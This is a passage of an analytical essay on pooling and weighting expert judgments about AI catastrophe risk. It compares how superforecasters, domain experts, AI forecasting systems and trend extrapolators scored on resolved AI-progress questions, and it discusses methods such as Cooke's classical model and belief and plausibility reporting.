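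The case against pooling starts from the difference between an elicitation and a poll. A pollster draws a random sample to estimate something about a population, so it makes sense to count how many respondents hold each view. Someone organising an elicitation picks experts to cover the main schools of thought, and a single outlier may turn out to be right. The share of panellists who hold a view is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is to be true, which is as much a problem for equal weights as for any others.

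Morgan and Keith would carry each expert's view through the analysis separately and see whether the disagreement changes the decision. Sometimes it doesn't, so there is no need to pool. If the experts' distributions largely overlap, the method of combining them hardly matters. If they barely overlap because the experts belong to rival schools, the 2009 guidance is to run the analysis once for each school instead of "papering them over". *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, contains the same advice.

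Their climate interviews show that a summary can hide disagreement among experts. In 1995 all but one of the 16 experts seemed to agree broadly on how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. But they disagreed on whether the temperature difference between the equator and the poles, a closely related quantity, would grow or shrink. In a later study, Morgan, Keith and Peter Adams asked 24 specialists how strongly airborne particles affect the climate. Thirteen gave ranges that extended below the one in the next report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and seven gave ranges that extended above it, even when the IPCC's range is read generously.

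Morgan wrote in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that combining experts' judgments makes sense in some cases and not in others. He was blunter in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based on that paper, where he said he generally thinks it better to display the range of judgments and not combine them. If the experts use very different models of the science, he said, the combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment".

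Morgan would keep every expert's figures but not average them. He wanted numbers because people use words such as "likely" to mean different things. When members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee put figures on that word, the lowest probability they would call likely varied by four orders of magnitude.

He was firmest about non-linear models, saying that analysts should never feed combined distributions into them. A two-step estimate of AI risk shows one problem with doing so. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that AI will soon outperform people at most work, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. Her overall estimate is 0.9%. Another expert gives 10% and 50%, so his is 5%. An analyst who averages each step separately gets 50% and 25.5%, which multiply to 12.75%, more than twice the higher of the two experts' overall estimates. To avoid this, analysts who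 collect a separate estimate for each step need to keep each expert's answers together.

### Averaging "almost none" and "high"

Even a single-step average can be strange. The midpoint between the skeptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% is 12.55%, about 125 times the skeptics' estimate and about half the concerned group's. Neither group's reasoning leads to that figure. Lohn recounts that the concerned group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

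Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a government has three options. It can do nothing, pay 5 units for a partial restriction that halves the risk, or pay 12 for a strict one that cuts the risk by 95%. The table gives the expected total cost at each estimate.

| Option | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 12.55% | Risk of 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 12.6 | 25.0 |
| Partial restriction | 5.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 |
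| Strict restriction | 12.0 | 12.6 | 13.3 |

The skeptics would do nothing, and the concerned group would choose the strict restriction. The partial restriction is best under the average, though neither group would pick it.

An official can reasonably believe the average even though nobody on the panel does. If she thinks each group is equally likely to be right, she should put the risk at 12.55%, and the partial restriction is her best choice if she has to act now.

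If she sees only the average, she can't tell whether the experts disagree. Research that showed which group was right before she acted would cut her expected cost from 11.3 to 6.7. If every expert had said 12.55%, the average would be the same, but there would be no dispute to resolve and she would gain nothing by waiting for an answer.

Equal weighting doesn't determine a single number either. An analyst could also treat the two groups equally by averaging the logarithms of their odds, which gives 1.8%, and at that probability the best option is to do nothing.

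The practical objection to keeping experts' estimates separate is that officials still have to decide. An official with ten estimates will combine them somehow, perhaps by trusting the expert she knows best, and nobody will be able to check how she did it. This already happens. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* reports that a limited search of government websites did not reveal how national panels count and weight their members' opinions.

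Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) argue in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that governments have to set priorities among risks and trade one off against another. They think this requires numbers and an integrated assessment, not only separate scenarios. Yet one of their examples shows the limits of averaging. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The mean of those answers is almost exactly half the higher one. An official would learn more from seeing which inputs the teams disagreed about than from that mean.

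The objection is a good reason to publish a pooled figure, but not to publish it alone. Some agencies have declined to pool anyway.

### Reporting belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes asking experts for more than a probability. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die: one has a star and two are blank. At least one side has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four do, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance, which here comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

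For AI risk, each expert would state three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C,  plausibility = C + I,  probability = C/(C + N).

An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% might have belief, disbelief and uncertainty of (0.25, 0.75, 0), meaning she claims to know the odds completely. She might instead have (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), meaning she has almost no evidence either way. Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could even have the same belief in catastrophe. Skeptics with (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) would give a probability of 0.1%, while concerned experts with (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) would give 25%. The two groups would then disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much is unknown.

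An analyst can also discount an expert she considers unreliable. If she rates the expert's reliability at 30%, she multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the rest into ignorance, so (0.2, 0.8, 0) becomes (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). Performance weighting instead gives the influence a low scorer loses to the other experts, which may make the pool look more certain. Seed scores could in principle set the reliability figure, though Lohn's 30% is only an illustration.

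Problems arise when the analyst combines experts. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and then how to treat conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule drops the conflicting part and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
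| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for AI experts who read the same papers. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which would give about 17% if neither expert admits any ignorance. He acknowledges that the variety of results is an important shortcoming and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. His main aim is clearer communication, but he also expects that making ignorance explicit will lead to more accurate risk assessments.

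Morgan, Keith and their co-editors had advised against something close to this in the US Climate Change Science Program guidance. They wrote that a probability already expresses uncertainty, and that adding uncertainty to it in public tends to start ideological fights about method. They made an exception for a case much like Lohn's, in which two experts both say 30% but one knows far more than the other. HaDuong (2008) had already applied the mathematics to the 16 climate experts' answers from 1995, using data that Keith supplied.

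Lohn's two extra questions would probably improve an AI survey even if nobody combined the answers. But the answers are hard to score. If an expert reports a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, almost no outcome could count against her, so her answers don't meet Cooke's requirement of empirical control.

### What would make the weights legitimate

Whether an expert given zero weight has a fair complaint depends on what legitimacy requires. If it requires only accuracy, performance weighting has a reasonable claim to legitimacy in fields where analysts have tested it on held-out questions. For AI catastrophe, that claim depends on whether experts who score well on the seed questions are also better at judging the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can yet check.

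Legitimacy might instead depend on a fair procedure. Performance weighting can meet Cooke's fairness condition, and meets it better than a chair who quietly discounts experts she considers cranks. But the condition doesn't rule out seed questions that happen to favor one school of thought.

Consent is harder to secure. Experts can agree to Cooke's rational consensus in advance if the organisers explain the rules. But a discontinuity theorist who thinks short-term questions are irrelevant may well refuse to join. The panel would then have everyone's consent because she isn't on it, and it would lack her point of view. The panel's agreement also doesn't bind the public, who would bear the risk.

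In principle, the method is transparent. Cooke and Goossens want all the data, including experts' names and answers, open to peer review. Many climate elicitations publish the names but not who gave which answer, to protect experts from peer pressure. If an AI panel did the same, outsiders would find it hard to challenge an individual's weight. Even if all the data were published, they would still need a way to contest the choice of experts, seed questions and target, and to get a reply.

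Cooke doesn't regard his four conditions as sufficient, so a critic can grant that the classical model meets all of them and still object that the people it affects never agreed to it. Experts consent more readily to equal weighting because none of them risks publicly receiving a weight of zero, but the organisers still owe outsiders an explanation of whom they invited and why.

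## Generalist forecasters and subject experts on scored AI questions

Superforecasters have the longest scored record of the four kinds of AI expert, which is a reason to expect performance weighting to favour them. LEAP includes 60 of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran in the early 2010s. The others did very well on the company Good Judgment's open forecasting site. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which superforecasters stayed ahead for several years, so luck is unlikely to explain their record. Superforecasters also spent more time on the early LEAP surveys than subject experts did, with a median of 90 minutes per survey compared with 44.

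Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. One LEAP question asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. People had solved one of these seven famous mathematical problems in the 25 years since a mathematics institute chose them. That is about 4% a year, which gives a base-rate estimate of about 10% for the period between the mid-2025 survey and the deadline. The median expert also said 10%, and superforecasters said much the same.

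In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Formal validation for the prize could take several years. Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that almost nobody predicted such progress in mathematics. Subject experts didn't foresee it either. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054. An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so this outcome doesn't discredit base rates. But the 4% figure came from years when only people were working on the problems, and it was a poor guide once AI was also being used to solve them.

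*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarizes wider research as showing that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields, but that skill at forecasting in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Whether superforecasters deserve more weight on AI therefore depends on how they have done on AI questions.

### The 2022 tournament, scored

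By September 2025, the answers were known for 38 XPT questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts and found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and the 57th percentile, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

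On AI, though, the two groups' forecasts differed noticeably. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top AI score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
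| Top AI score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose an official trusts the two groups equally at first, then shifts her trust in proportion to the probability each gave to these outcomes. If the four outcomes were independent, the domain experts would end up with about 98% of the weight. But the outcomes weren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. If together they provided only as much information as one typical question, the domain experts would still get 74%, although they too gave the outcomes less than one chance in four on average.

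An earlier contest produced a similar ranking. From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the results. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the crowd forecasts on the site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

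Superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters apparently expected less from new technology in general than experts did. This made them less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on climate, which probably helps explain why the two groups' overall scores were level.

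Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which kept moving as before. On questions about unlikely events, a no-change forecast can outscore an accurate one. If ten independent events each have a 3% chance, about three times in four none of them happens, and then someone who said 0% for each scores better than someone who correctly said 3%. An analyst who let the no-change algorithm compete for weight on such questions could end up with a panel that gave any unprecedented catastrophe no chance.

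Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than picking the right group did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about 1 standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times the largest gap between groups. But there is only weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat a forecast of "no change", and they did not beat trend extrapolation. These results support equal weights more than they support giving extra weight to either superforecasters or domain experts. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on existential risk.

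### LEAP forecasts against outcomes

LEAP provides a more recent test. In October 2026 Todd compared its forecasts, including his own, with what had happened since. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that only AI company leaders had mostly overestimated it, though slightly. LEAP's own publications support his main point, that nearly everyone underestimated progress, but give less support to his ranking of superforecasters below experts.

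| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, superforecasters similar | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, superforecasters similar | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey; 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
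| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a result of 40.7% for the end of 2025, which respondents to a separate survey by AI Digest had predicted almost exactly. The median 75th percentile among LEAP's experts was 41.3%, so the result fell just inside a typical expert's middle 50% range. For the end of 2027, their median 75th percentile was 70%, and models passed that more than a year early. The same experts were reasonably calibrated six months ahead but much too cautious two years ahead, so scoring experts on questions that resolve quickly may not show how well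 they forecast further ahead.

Todd probably judges his own forecast too harshly. He says he forecast 32% by the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so he seems to have misdated it by a year. If so, his forecast was about 9 points too low.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts in November and December 2025, and a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The hard subset had only 15 problems, according to a comment under the institute's post, so each problem is worth nearly 7 percentage points. The median forecast of 14% meant about two problems solved, the 33% score meant five, and Todd's figure of 53% would mean eight. The forecasts were clearly too low, but it would be rash to base anyone's weight on such a small test.

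The miss on work hours may reflect the baseline panellists were given rather than their judgement about AI. LEAP showed them a baseline of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4.1%. Panellists who expected 4% by the end of 2025 were therefore predicting that use would double. Measured from the corrected baseline, use rose by about 40%, which is slower growth than they expected. An expert who knew only the 2% figure would have lost accuracy through no fault of her own.

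Todd also writes that most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and that models reached that level in April. The Forecasting Research Institute gives somewhat higher medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours. The result METR published on 8 May, 3 hours 6 minutes, was just short of both, but more than seven months of the year remained, and the record had been only 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

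These results provide little evidence about whether superforecasters did worse than experts. In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found no statistical difference between the groups on 69% of forecasts about AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%, so experts should score slightly better if AI progresses quickly. Most of the largest disagreements are on questions that nobody can score yet. For example, the median expert thought that driverless cars would provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median superforecaster thought 2%.

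Early scoring is also biased towards people who gave high numbers. A scorecard drawn up in October 2026 can show that a benchmark forecast for 2027 was too low, if the record has already passed it, but can't yet show that one was too high. Some cautious forecasts have held up so far. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

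### When superforecasters expect faster progress

By spring 2026, superforecasters were no longer consistently more cautious than experts. In its April and May survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would first have an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date than experts for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century (2047 versus 2050).

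The superforecasters revised their estimates of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts did. In mid-2025 and again in 2026, panellists estimated where that effect would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of past technologies, where 7 is the level of credit cards and 8 is the level of electricity. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The larger revision fits the superforecasters' claim to be good at updating, although in Steinhardt's contest superforecasters had been slow to learn from their errors.

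Even 2028 may be too late an estimate. Murphy and colleagues think METR's time horizons have probably been growing between fourfold and tenfold a year. At fourfold growth, a time horizon of 3.5 hours would reach eight hours in about seven months. Both groups' forecasts for reaching eight hours therefore imply that growth will slow sharply after 2026, and the experts' forecast implies a greater slowdown.

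Which group gains from performance weighting could therefore depend on when the organisers score the forecasts. Scoring the XPT's AI questions would have favoured domain experts, since experts who started with higher expectations got more credit for the surprises of 2022 to 2025. If the organisers wait for the eight-hour milestone and it arrives by 2028, that question will favour superforecasters, and those who raised their expectations faster may get more credit for the next surprises. Neither result would show that one group is better at forecasting AI in general.

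### Individual scores

Because the weights go to individuals, differences between group medians matter less than they seem to. Suppose a panel has ten superforecasters and ten domain experts whose scores are normally distributed, and one group's average is 0.18 standard deviations higher, as in the XPT. The top scorer, who often gets all the weight, would come from the better group only about 59% of the time.

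LEAP's forecasters differ enough for individual scores to matter. Disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Their jobs explain very little of the disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, not many more than the 5% expected by chance.

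A group median can hide large differences between forecasters, as it did on the programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a score of 33% by the end of 2030, and a model reached that level within weeks. But a quarter of the superforecasters, supposedly the cautious group, had predicted at least 60% by that date. If all 60 superforecasters answered, about 15 of them were far more bullish than the typical expert. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and see what they believe about other topics.

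Five LEAP forecasts are too few to tell whether Todd tends to underestimate AI progress. He counts three of his as inside his stated ranges and two as misses, both much too slow. If those were the 25th-to-75th-percentile ranges that LEAP normally collects, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect about two or three hits in five, so he did fine by that measure. But both misses were in the same direction and about AI benchmarks, so he may have been unlucky once, or he may have a lasting tendency to expect too little progress.

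### Machine forecasters

The top scorer on a future panel might be an AI system. In 2024 *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* introduced ForecastBench, which compares models with people on questions whose answers are still unknown. The best models then did about as well as the median of people with little or no forecasting experience, and significantly worse than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions from prediction markets. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

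Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, disputes how much this means. Its paper *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data look-ups. It also suggests the machines may be copying market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Copying would matter a great deal for a risk panel, because a machine could get a high weight by repeating good market prices on the seed questions, then have no reliable price to copy on the target question.

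Metaculus's FutureEval contest pits ten of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots lost by an average of 20 points per question. By spring 2026 they were 1.25 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. The next gap was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so weighting every bot equally would waste much of this skill.

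The individual rankings matter more for performance weighting, but are mixed. In FutureEval's summer contest, people took the top four places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Robert de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus tournament that summer, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. A year earlier, he had written that language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

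Machines may be weaker at forecasting AI progress than at forecasting other subjects. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its solution to one within months. Some of the experts he spoke to don't think there is a real anomaly. If he is right, a machine could earn weight in a forecast through its accuracy on general questions and still underestimate AI progress, as superforecasters have.

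The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes machine-made estimates of AI risk on a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the unweighted median of four models' forecasts. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the September 2026 figures for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Deadline | AIRO median | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
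| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts also differ from one another. For 2050, Claude Opus 5's estimate was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%, so the weighted result would depend heavily on which model did best on the seed questions. The institute chooses models for their general capability, not their forecasting records. It also collects conditional forecasts from them, and the estimated risk by 2030 was 1.42 times as high conditional on AI capability in March 2027 being at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

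Machines could quite easily get most of the weight in a performance-weighted panel. Suppose one of ten human experts has a statistical accuracy of 0.3 and the other nine fall below the cut-off, which would be a fairly ordinary result. If the organisers add a machine that scores 0.6 with equally concentrated ranges, it gets two-thirds of the weight. Four such machines would get 89% between them. If the human expert's estimate were 2% and the machines' were 6%, the pooled estimate would be 5.6%.

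Adding AI models costs almost nothing, and four models trained on much the same text and given the same news could count as four experts while providing little more information than one. Their scores on yes-or-no questions also don't show that they would do well at estimating the ranges the classical model needs. The institute planned to add range questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

An expert who lost her influence this way could object to who made the models, a complaint she could not make about human rivals. The AIRO dashboard launched with four models, all made by OpenAI and Anthropic. If the organisers of a human panel gave 89% of the weight to employees of two AI developers, people would object to the conflict of interest however well those employees had scored.

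## Trend extrapolators and machine-learning practitioners

Trend extrapolators base their claim to authority on measured trends. Anyone can check their forecasts against published series. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the pooled human forecasts in the XPT failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Practitioners rely on first-hand experience of building AI systems, and they may hear about a new method months before it affects published data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this direct technical knowledge as the strength of expert surveys.

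Nobody seems to have scored both groups on the same questions. The closest evidence comes from one survey of online volunteers, many of whom extrapolated trends, and four surveys of published AI researchers.

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard of the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter, so the sample was self-selected. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

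| Quantity | Value given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
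| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median was 20 points too low for Cybench, about half the true figure for revenue, and about three times too high for public concern. Epoch suspects that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate.

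Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the answer. That is close to good calibration, and most experts in classical-model panels do much worse. But ranges were optional, and the roughly one-third of respondents who gave usable ones may have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld percentage may also be out of date, because Epoch raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Organisers of a weighted panel would have to decide whether to recalculate the experts' weights after a correction like that.

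Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, but many respondents made the same mistake about weapons, doubting that models would give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

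People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against 0.059 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Weights based on these benchmarks would therefore have shifted a lot of influence between individuals but hardly any between the two groups.

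People can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what follows from them. Epoch's example is Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. An important part of their disagreement is whether benchmark gains measure progress towards human-level AI, and a seed question about next year's score can't settle that.

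### How extrapolation fails

An extrapolation can depend on where the trend starts. Suppose a quantity doubles once a year for five years and then doubles twice in the sixth. It has grown about 2.2-fold a year on average, but fourfold in the latest year. Over the next two years, it would grow about fivefold at the average rate and sixteenfold at the latest rate. Todd faced a choice like this in early 2025, when AI capabilities had been improving faster since 2024 but might have returned to the older trend. He often forecast halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued.

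An outdated baseline causes similar errors. AI Digest gave respondents a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure supplied, and applying that multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. In proportional terms, the old baseline accounts for about half of the error. Epoch attributes more of the error to growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year when many respondents were extrapolating two- or threefold growth.

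Todd also admits to reading benchmark growth on the wrong scale. If a score is growing steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads the first rise as two percentage points will expect the score to go from 10% to only 12%.

The logarithmic scale stops working near the top, since a score of 60% can't double. An extrapolator can avoid this problem by using odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If the odds double every six months, a score of 10% becomes 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78% and 88% over three years. The gain in each half-year grows from 8 points to 17 and then shrinks to 10, although the odds grow at a constant rate.

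Even on the right scale, an extrapolator has to guess where the ceiling is. Some AI Digest respondents argued that SWE-Bench scores would rise quickly through the middle of the curve and level off at around 90%, but the scores reached only 81%. Epoch found that models had together solved 87% of the problems, more than any single model had. On RE-Bench, a few people forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8, probably because they hadn't checked it.

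Trends also break. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The median among people who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. The near-perfect overall median of 40% combines early forecasts that were much too low with later ones that were somewhat too high. An expert's score on this question could therefore depend more on when she answered than on her skill.

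Sometimes a change in scores reflects a change in measurement rather than in the underlying trend. The 24% for o3 was OpenAI's own figure, whereas Epoch measured about 18.7% and used its own tests for the final result. A line drawn from the 24% to the final result therefore joins two different series. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so the year's scores aren't strictly comparable either.

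### Arguing from how the systems work

A few dozen AI Digest respondents explained their forecasts. Some ignored the trend and argued from how AI systems and their developers behave. Practitioners claim to be good at this kind of reasoning, but its results here were mixed.

On Cybench, respondents who gave low forecasts said the tasks looked hard. Many also thought that developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On OSWorld, cautious respondents pointed out that language models struggle with images. But models can do much of that benchmark without the graphical interface. Few people seem to have known this at the time, though someone who had built a computer-using agent might have.

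Inside knowledge can also lead to forecasts that are too high. The Epoch researcher who wrote the analysis thought a FrontierMath score of about 75% was reasonable for the end of 2025, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But the difficulty levels were a poor guide to what models could solve, and the score was 40.7%.

### What published researchers predicted

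The largest collection of practitioners' forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. According to its *FAQ*, in 2023 the team invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, without mentioning risk, and paid those who took part. About 15% responded. These samples represent AI researchers far better than AI Digest's volunteers do, but the respondents were not necessarily better forecasters. They spent about 15 minutes on the survey, and many had given little thought to AI's long-term effects.

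In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. The 2016 researchers did well. Six of their median dates were too early and six were too late. They were badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would have mastered.

The researchers surveyed in 2022 answered the same questions and did much worse. AI reached nine of the milestones before their median dates, and they had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already reached three of the nine before the survey began. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

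Some of this imbalance was inevitable. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023, so none of those forecasts could yet have turned out too early. But that does not explain a gap as large as the one between three months and ten years. The researchers were also poor at judging which milestones would come first. The correlation between the order they expected and what AI achieved was only 0.1 to 0.2.

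Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a delay that sounded reasonable, without working out a date. The typical median date was three years later in the second survey, which took place six years after the first. If researchers always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, and AI manages it in 2023, performance weighting would give a high weight to those who answered in 2016 and none to those who answered in 2022, even though both groups chose their answers in the same way.

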